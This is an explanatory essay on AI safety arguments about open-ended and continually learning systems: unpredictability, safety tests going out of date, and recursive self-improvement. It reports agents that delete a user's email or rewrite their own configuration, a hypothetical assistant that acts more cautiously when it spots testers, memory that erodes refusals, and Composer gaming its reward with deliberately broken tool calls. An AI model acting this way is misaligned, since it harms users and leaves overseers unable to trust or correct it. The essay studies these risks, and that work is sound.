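To show that the machines were original, Wiener relied on the impressions of people who had played against them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or game strategies. An observer studies the artifacts and tries to predict later ones. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

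**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

**Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, error(t′, T) < error(t, T)

Novelty means that if the observer stops watching, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder for them to predict. Learnability means that the more artifacts the observer has seen, the better they can predict any later one. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading a laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper they read makes the later ones less surprising.

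The novelty and learnability conditions each exclude a kind of noise. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned its distribution, the static never becomes more surprising. A television that keeps switching at random between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

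Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, learned partly by playing against itself, a method that Hughes and colleagues trace back to Samuel. Professionals thought many of its winning moves improbable, and people who studied them played better against it. For strong players, AlphaGo was therefore both novel and learnable. An average player eventually cannot work out how to improve by studying superhuman play, so AlphaGo stops being open-ended for that player. The definition thus excludes a machine that no human can follow, the case that would have worried Wiener most.

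Both formulas describe what the observer learns, and neither requires the system to learn. A fixed copy of Wikipedia, for example, may be open-ended to a person who reads it in order of difficulty, until their memory is full. MENACE, conversely, can learn without end but isn't open-ended. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* is about the safety of open-ended AI, but its title equates open-endedness with endless learning. An argument about open-endedness applies to only some endless learners.

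### From unpredictable to unsafe

That article is based on *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, who published an earlier version of their case in 2025. They start from the novelty condition, under which some later artifact will seem less probable than the ones before it, whatever an observer knows today. A system that makes scientific discoveries might produce many harmless ones and then one that helps somebody build a biological weapon, and nobody could predict at the outset which discoveries it would make. They conclude that open-ended systems are unpredictable by nature and that this limits how well people can anticipate harm.

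A chess engine's moves are also unpredictable. A spectator who guesses each move correctly 30% of the time has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of guessing forty in a row. Yet she can be almost certain that the engine would beat her. The formal definition allows for this because the observer chooses what to predict. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows perfect Go and tries to predict only how often a program will win against it. The oracle never finds the program novel, even if its moves look strange to everyone else.

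Safety requires people to predict harm, which they can sometimes do without predicting much else. Sheth and colleagues measure harm with a function separate from the observer's prediction error, and the novelty condition does not connect the two. They acknowledge a similar gap in their argument about alignment (whether a system's behaviour fits human values), because its conclusion does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

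They answer that a chess engine's victory is predictable because the engine has a fixed goal, which open-ended systems lack. This is a fair point, but we can also predict some of a system's behavior from what it can reach. If a program searches for new theorems on a computer with no network connection or attached equipment, we know it won't order chemicals, even though we can't foresee which theorems it will find. Such a prediction becomes less useful once somebody acts on the program's output, since a person who reads about a harmful discovery can use it outside the computer.

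Predictions based on a good record are less reliable than they look. Researchers used an automated search to find strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and some of these strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs' many earlier wins had not been against opponents who played this way. A predictable system is also not always safe, as the bottle factory example shows. Unpredictability does not show that a system is dangerous, but it means that the system's makers need some other way to show that it is safe.

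### An observer who keeps watching

The novelty condition describes someone who has stopped watching the system. Under the learnability condition, someone who keeps watching gets better at predicting every later artifact. This seems to answer Wiener, but how much it helps depends on how fast the prediction error grows as the system continues.

Suppose the error is T − t, the number of artifacts from the last one seen to the one being predicted. Both conditions hold. The error for the twentieth artifact is 10 after ten artifacts and 1 after nineteen. The error for the next artifact is always 1, so an observer who sees every artifact keeps up forever. Now suppose the error is 2T − t. Both conditions still hold, but the error for the next artifact is T + 1, which is 21 for the twentieth and 101 for the hundredth. Even an observer who sees every artifact falls further behind. The definition permits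 both cases, so it guarantees that seeing more artifacts reduces the error in predicting a given later one, but not that an observer can keep up.

Even in the more favorable case, the observer needs time to study each artifact. Suppose a system produces 100 artifacts a day and the observer can study 10. After thirty days, the observer has studied 300 out of 3,000, and the observer's error for the next one is about 2,700. If the same system produced the same artifacts at only 10 a day, the observer would finish each day's artifacts before the next day's arrived, and the error would never exceed 10.

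This is Wiener's point about two time scales, the part of his argument that has held up best. A learning machine can produce things people don't yet understand, and its speed determines whether they understand them before it matters. This gives some support to proposals to slow development, although a slower pace helps only if somebody uses the extra time to study what the system produces.

### Speed, novelty and safety

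Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off among speed, novelty, and safety. Speed is the rate at which a system produces new artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They claim that improving any two of these "necessarily degrades the third" because of the core properties of open-ended exploration.

They offer no proof, and none can be derived from their definition. It is stated in terms of the number of artifacts, not time, so a system that satisfies both conditions at one artifact per second would also satisfy them at one per year. A trade-off follows only if we also assume that people have a limited capacity to check artifacts. Ten reviewers working eight hours each can check 40 artifacts a day if each takes two hours. If more original artifacts take four hours each, they can check only 20. Once the reviewers are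 fully occupied, producing artifacts faster or making them more original leaves some unchecked.

Below that limit, however, a system can speed up without becoming less safe, and a tool that halves the checking time allows more novelty at the old speed with every artifact still checked. Sheth and colleagues propose research on such tools, including cheap automatic monitors that screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more expensive supervisors. The constraint they describe is therefore better understood as a capacity for checking that people can increase. That capacity may still be small in practice, particularly if novelty makes the automatic monitors unreliable too.

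The evidence offered for the three-way trade-off comes from OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users, its public registry of add-on skills had grown to over 5,400, and a security audit had found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. These figures fit the idea that growth can outpace safety work, but they don't establish a three-way trade-off because there is no slower-growing or less novel registry to compare them with.

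Two OpenClaw incidents are more informative, and both resemble Wiener's examples. In one, a user had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed its contents and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The harm came from the lost instruction and the lack of a working off switch, not from any novel behavior. Similarly, the sorcerer's apprentice in Wiener's article sets a broom to carry water and can't make it stop.

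In the other incident, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This is closer to the danger of continued learning, since the agent was altering the text meant to guide it, and any test of the earlier version would have gone out of date. But anybody could follow one edit a night to a text file, and the people responsible, like the owner of the bottle factory, had time to look but didn't.

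### Creativity and control

People who understand a system may still be unable to steer it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended search is hard to steer because its designer influences the results only indirectly. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but a designer of open-ended search, like someone regulating an economy, sets up an environment and some incentives and hopes that something useful emerges.

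The incentives a designer sets may not lead to what the designer wants, and the agents that emerge may pursue something other than what the incentives reward. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded only survival and reproduction, but it produced humans, who have desires that once served reproduction and who now use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues partly welcome this kind of departure, because much of what people value, such as justice and intellectual life, would disappear if everybody ruthlessly maximised their number of descendants. A designer who prevented all such departures might also prevent the discoveries that made open-ended search attractive.

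Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension with two imaginary societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including more effective ways to cause harm. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers badly. The researchers don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

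The evidence from biology on whether people can control open-ended search is mixed. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so deliberate selection can reshape what evolution has made. But interventions in wild ecosystems have often gone wrong. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

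They do propose an experiment in which researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies produced different artifacts but similar amounts of harm, then, as with the chess engine, researchers could predict what matters for safety without predicting the details. If the amount of harm also varied widely, the argument that the system is unsafe because it is unpredictable would be much stronger for that system.

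The foxes and the toads also suggest that the argument about speed needs qualifying. Neither animal breeds too fast for people to observe. The fox breeders could examine each generation before they chose the parents of the next, and a bad choice affected only the animals in their cages. The people who released the toads had years to watch them spread but had no way to take them back.

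## The argument that continued learning makes safety tests out of date

Before a company releases a language model, its staff and sometimes a government institute try to make the model misbehave. They ask it for malware or for help with a biological weapon, and record how often it refuses. The developers then freeze the model, so users get the weights that the testers examined, and the results stay informative until the next version comes out. If the model kept learning after release, its users would soon have a system that nobody had tested.

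Continued learning makes a safety test out of date only if it can change what the test measured. MENACE alters its bead counts after every game, but it can only pick a square, so a finding that it is harmless never goes out of date. Anyone who relies on an old test of a more capable learner needs a similar reason to expect that its behaviour will not change much.

Small changes can add up to a large loss of safety. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by no more than half a percentage point compared with the previous version. Forty such updates can lower the rate from 99% to 79%, even though each one passes. The developer could prevent this by comparing each update with the version that testers examined.

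An out-of-date test isn't evidence that a system has become dangerous, since the system may have become safer. People need new evidence to know which has happened. Only experiments can show whether learning systems tend to become safer or more dangerous.

### A coding assistant after six months

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

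Barez describes how CodeBot might change over six months without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request and say they need the code for authorised security testing. Many are telling the truth, and CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, so it gradually gives way to anyone who pushes back. It may also learn to recognise the formal phrasing used by people testing it and become more cautious with them than with ordinary users.

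The loss of refusals and the growth in hacking skill follow fairly directly from the way CodeBot learns, but it would learn caution around testers only if it were tested while learning. Barez points out that continuous testing could cause this, since the tests would become part of the training material. Testers can avoid that by copying the weights and testing only the copy, with learning switched off. This is affordable if all users share one CodeBot, but probably not if each of a million users has a separately trained one.

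CodeBot could also lose its refusals through catastrophic forgetting, because the weights that produce them overlap with those that hold the model's skills.

Barez limits his argument to changes in weights, because people can delete harmful notes from a stored memory. But deletion helps only if someone can tell which notes cause the harm, and researchers have since made agents less safe using notes that came entirely from harmless tasks.

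### How aims could change after release

CodeBot's abilities and habits change, but its aims may stay the same. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a system's aims might also change.

One concern is that developers lose control over what the system generalises from its experience. Before release, they can choose the training tasks and remove any that reward bad conduct, but after release the system learns from whatever job it is doing, and that job may reward the wrong things. The post compares this to billing by the hour, which can make people less honest about how they spend their time.

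There is some evidence that narrow training has unexpectedly broad effects. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" style of conversation. They also cite experiments in which training models on one kind of bad behaviour made them misbehave in unrelated areas. In all these cases people chose the training material and were still surprised by the result, so they have even less reason to expect good results from material that nobody chose.

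The system may also revise its own objectives. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization", which means that an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person does this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about total welfare. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest may find that these goals conflict and rank one above the others. If the agent stores that ranking, it will start from it next time.

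The post concedes that several researchers doubt that agents will question their highest goals at all. The case for this route rests on reasoning about what capable agents would find useful and on analogies with philosophers, so it is much more speculative than the case for unexpected generalisation.

The remaining route is for values to spread between copies through shared memory. If a thousand copies of an agent use the same notes, one copy's conclusion can affect all of them. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post summarises, thinks dangerous values have an advantage here, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a motive to write notes that pass this desire on, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task has none. Some chatbot personas have spread in a similar but indirect way, by persuading users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other conversations.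 The post gives no example of harmful values spreading directly through a shared memory.

All three routes are more dangerous if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version testers examined and people cannot read the changes. When the changes are short notes in plain English, a monitor can look for a new objective and someone can delete it. Readable memory may even make a system easier to supervise than a frozen model, because it gives the monitor more to examine.

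### Agents that change their own parts

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves through changes to their model, memory, tools or workflow. The paper calls self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution".

Only the systems in the model group changed their weights. Absolute-Zero sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts. AgentGen generates planning tasks for an agent to train on, and SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises the kinds of steps it recently failed at. Shao and colleagues compared the models before and after this training on standard sets of harmful requests and risky situations. Every model that trained on its own data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Absolute-Zero's safety declined gradually over 200 training steps,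 with tests every ten steps. SEAgent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as "base" models, which developers have not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. Those models had less safety training to lose, so their results are weaker evidence about a finished product than SEAgent's loss of refusals.

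The memory experiments did not change the models' weights. A coding agent called SE-Agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes, and 54.4% with the notes in its context window. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused produced such code.

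Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In about 72% of cases on average, the seven models they tested, including GPT-5, chose an action that had earned good ratings but was bad for the user or the business. They never did so without the history. In one case, the model told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. The researchers designed these histories to make a bad shortcut look attractive, so the 72% measures how easily memory can mislead a model, not how often it does so in ordinary use.

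A simulated customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, then became much less safe. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. A safety test at round 50 would not have predicted the change.

The evidence on tools is weaker. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then reuse it on a job where it could be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This figure measures how often the agents were careless, but not how much less safe they became by keeping their tools. When Shao and colleagues offered agents 371 pieces of outside software with hidden malicious code,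 even the best model refused only 7.28%. Telling it to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%, which suggests that much of the problem was the lack of such an instruction.

A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow, or sequence of steps, that scored best on coding problems. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and selected one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the design looked harmless. The selection step favoured more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful when the request was harmful.

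Simple remedies helped but didn't restore the original level of safety. For example, telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

### Learning from harmless tasks

The SE-Agent result might also be explained by prompt length, because notes make the prompt longer and language models can become less reliable with long prompts, whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026).

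The researchers used agents built on seven language models with fixed weights. The agents carried out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and software condensed each experience into a note stored in memory. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, adding the three most relevant notes to each prompt. In one version the memory was complete before these tests began, and in the other the agents kept adding to it during the tests.

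With the completed memory, the agents carried out harmful tasks more often in all 21 combinations of model and test, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Some of the increases are small enough to be due to chance, and the combinations are not independent, but it would be very surprising for chance to produce 21 increases and no decreases.

Zhao and colleagues checked the effect of length by removing the notes and lengthening the standing instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that succeeded on the BrowserART test with the memory that kept growing.

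| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference on this test, so the content of the notes caused most of the change. The household results are less clear. For Qwen3-235B, the notes raised the rate by 2.6 points, and the longer instructions lowered it by the same amount.

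Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most described how to get things done, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, and none described when to stop. The notes made the agent more inclined to act, and retrieving more of them at once made this worse.

The notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly in some cases, including 39% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's changes from safe to unsafe on the household test. The agent had previously done no harm in those cases partly because it could not complete the task, so the notes had made it more competent without necessarily weakening its restraint.

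The researchers also added notes from 50 harmful tasks. When these notes recorded refusals, they largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Whether continued learning makes an agent more willing to do harm therefore depends on what it learns from, and most ordinary work consists of tasks to complete rather than refuse.

These results show a direction of change, but we can't use them to estimate how far a commercial product would drift. The agents were research software working on simulated tasks, most of the models date from 2025, and the longest runs lasted about 800 steps. Products may also have filters that block some of the harmful output. But a product that puts stored notes into a model's context window uses the same mechanism, and its users may keep it running for years.

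### What products learned after release by late 2026

In late 2026, the weights of leading models still changed very little after release, as far as public evidence shows. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2 October 2026), describes the weights of released language models as largely static. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, as Transformer reported. Companies have a commercial reason to keep weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM argues in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that users trust a model because what worked yesterday should work today.

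On 27 October, Google Research described a method in which a model collects new information while it is in use, then goes offline for a "sleep" phase. During this phase, software moves the new information into previously dormant weights, and the model trains on examples it has generated. When the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another, it kept almost all of its ability to translate the earlier ones. The method follows training rules set by people. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes its use in a product only as a possibility. If Google did use it, the end of each sleep phase would be a convenient time to test the new version.

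Memory is already common in AI products. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. OpenAI introduced agents called Dots on 29 September. Each has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 applications and keeps working after the user leaves. Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that Dots retain context across projects and that Meta's agent Muse uses remembered details in later tasks.

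If learning includes lasting changes to the whole system, these products learn after release even though the models inside them are frozen. These changes can matter a lot. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that, in some search tasks, training the tools around a fixed model worked as well as training the model and needed far fewer examples. Testing only the model therefore leaves out part of the system people will use.

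The closest real equivalent of CodeBot is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' reactions, adjusts all of the model's weights accordingly, checks the result on a set of tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Each version is frozen while people use it, so Composer doesn't quite fit Barez's description. But if an outside institute took two weeks to examine one version, and Cursor released an update every five hours, the institute's report would describe a model that was about 67 versions old.

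Composer also provides real examples of training on users' reactions going wrong. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and they corrected the reward. Neither fault was dangerous, and the quick repair counts in favour of systems that people watch closely. However, Jackson and colleagues describe the tests before each release as a check that the new version is no worse than the last, and they don't mention any outside safety review.

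### Testing a system's course over time

Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, accept that a single test is not enough for a system that keeps learning. They say that testing after every change would be ideal but isn't feasible when a general-purpose system learns separately from each user. They propose that testers study trajectories, the courses that a system's behaviour can take as it learns.

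Before release, testers would put copies of the system through long series of interactions in a closed environment. Some inputs would be scripted, some would come from simulated users, and in some runs the system would choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the testers would suspend learning, run the usual tests and record how the results had changed. They would then use these records to train a monitor to predict how a system's behaviour will change, given its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. After release, the monitor could warn people before a system became unsafe.

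The runs in the closed environment give a statistical guarantee like the thermostat's. If 300 independent runs all stay safe, testers can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of such runs go wrong. That may not be good enough, because if a million users each have a system, 1% is 10,000 systems. The guarantee also applies only to users who behave like the simulated ones, and an attacker will not.

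Pacchiardi and colleagues admit two more fundamental obstacles. The system may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If a difference doubles with every update, one that starts at one part in a million is as large as the whole after 20 updates. A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into and rarely leaves. If every run settles into a harmless pattern, researchers learn nothing about a harmful pattern that no run came near. The customer-service agent that began to favour refunds may be an example, since each refund that earned a good rating would have strengthened the habit.

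One pair of diverging runs is enough to show that a system is chaotic, but no number of orderly runs can prove that it isn't. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it an open question how common these problems are in practice, and they want researchers to test existing systems to find out.

They also suggest that developers choose ways of learning that are easier to predict. One option is a "contractive" update rule, in which each update shrinks the difference between two copies of the system that receive the same input. If every update shrinks it by 10%, only about half a percent of the original difference remains after 50 updates. Such a system is easy to predict, but the effect of any single experience fades at the same rate, so the system forgets, even though people want it to keep learning so that it will remember.

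Testing over time is harder when the system influences its own experience. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that a robot which chooses its own tasks may score well on a fixed test because it avoids situations where it is likely to fail. Composer did something similar when it asked questions instead of making risky edits. Checks made when a system changes may also predict its later performance poorly. In the experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the assessment of an update when the agent adopted it matched the results on new tasks only about 56% of the time.

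Developers would have to adopt all of this voluntarily. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market pressure and concern for reputation to persuade only some of them, and leave the question of rules for systems that learn in use to later work.

Even a timely warning helps only if somebody can undo the change. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 683 papers, found plenty of research on blocking harmful inputs and actions but little on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. For example, an agent may read a misleading note, write a procedure based on it and share the procedure with other agents. Deleting the note doesn't remove the procedure. The developers could restore the tested version, with its original memory and tools, but they would lose everything useful the agent had learned since.

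## The argument that self-improvement has no ceiling

The argument about outdated safety tests requires only that a system changes after release. A system that also got better at changing itself would be more worrying, because each improvement could help produce the next. The classic statement of that worry is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a mathematician, had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War.

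### Good's argument and its gap

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this passage as the basic argument for a singularity. Good also called the machine the last invention that people would ever need to make. In the version that Bookmate reproduces, he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

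The step from the definition to better machines is sound, but the step from better machines to an explosion isn't. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and the gains go on halving. Every machine in the series is better than the one before, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's conclusion needs three further assumptions:

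- Machines can do the research that improves machines, or nearly all of it.
- Each gain makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
- Nothing else that research requires, such as computing power or experiments, runs short.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that self-improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Self-improvement therefore does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

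"Recursive self-improvement" has become a confusing term. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several rival uses. Some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mostly avoid the term and ask when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI causes progress to accelerate even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay the same.

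### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and the total time never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, however many doublings there are. If each doubling instead takes 1.1 times as long as the one before, the doublings keep slowing down and the total time has no upper bound.

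| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 16 years | 57 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. With a ratio of 0.8, the fortieth doubling would take about an hour and a half, which is too short to build a chip or run a large experiment. Some physical limit would therefore stop the process before month 60, but we can't tell from the arithmetic whether it would stop after three doublings or thirty. With a ratio of 1.1, ability would also eventually pass any given level if no physical limit stopped it, so whether there is an explosion depends on the ratio and not on the lack of a ceiling.

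To apply this to real systems, we need a measure that can double. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same level of ability with half the training compute. Let ε be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1% and outside inputs stay fixed. If ε is constant, each doubling takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the one before. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 1.32, and a ratio of 1.1 to about 0.86. Doublings get faster when ε is above 1 and slower when it is below 1, because a system that is 1% more efficient also needs a 1% larger gain to reach its next doubling.

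Research on industries from farming to semiconductors, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, puts ε well below 1. Steady progress there has required more and more researchers. Good's argument depends on AI being different, because better algorithms produce more capable systems and those systems then help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a sum:

ε = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on discovery)

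For instance, suppose the direct effect is 0.6. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.5% to ability, and each 1% of ability adds 0.9% to the rate of discovery, the product is 0.45 and the total is 1.05, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips lowers 0.9 to 0.7, the total is 0.95 and progress slows. Progress could therefore accelerate at one laboratory and slow at another, even if their AI systems are similar.

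An observed acceleration doesn't show which side we are on. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if enough people join in and share their results. AI companies' staff and chips have both roughly tripled each year, by the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use. Some of the recent progress would have happened without feedback from AI.

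### What could hold the process up

If AI makes 90% of research instantaneous and people still do the remaining 10% at their old pace, research becomes at most ten times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code for staff to check. A company in a hurry could remove this bottleneck by checking less, so it offers weaker protection than a shortage of electricity would.

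Uneven progress within the technology has a similar effect. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient but can't improve the other, the total computing power needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while, then slows until AI can also improve the other process. Some processes also have low ceilings. If software already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, better software can at most double that performance.

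Experiments also need chips. Their review includes an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand automated researchers who all need the same chips will spend most of their time waiting. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, but the results are inconclusive. Research steps that have to be done in sequence also limit progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report in which Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI writes that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after machines do all the research.

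Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they help. Other research cited by Cunningham and colleagues shows that past algorithmic progress has been faster at the largest scales. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them, so ability stops rising if compute stays fixed. They add that companies may have found this kind of algorithm because they were expanding their compute and looked for methods that suited it. A company with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find different methods.

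Data may also run short, and slow experiments may limit the acceleration to some subjects. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow, checkable tasks is more likely in the near term than one across the economy. Even a narrow acceleration could be dangerous, because a machine can also check immediately whether it has broken into a computer.

Some of these bottlenecks would ease as AI improved, because more capable systems would earn companies more money to spend on chips and data. This loop is slower than one that runs purely through software. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but that uncertainty is not a reason to expect one.

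### Measurements from 2026

Good's assumption that machines can do the research has become much more plausible during 2026. In September Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and over 90% of the work was at this level or above. At level 4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do, tests a solution and puts it into use with nobody involved. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

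According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records for this index. The index shows who does the work, but not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time, and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher, but nobody can calculate it from the index.

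According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI makes its internal research significantly faster, but that it doesn't yet believe the work is going twice as fast as it otherwise would. Yet Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff in one survey estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. These figures are compatible if writing code was never the main constraint on research, which is what Amdahl's law would lead us to expect. Some of the extra code may also be of little value.

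Staff surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR reviewed the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it. Public tests are limited evidence too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites one in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later, but Anthropic says such tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

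An OpenAI chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher went from spending close to zero a day on coding agents in February to about $600 a day by late August. Researchers evidently find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its results.

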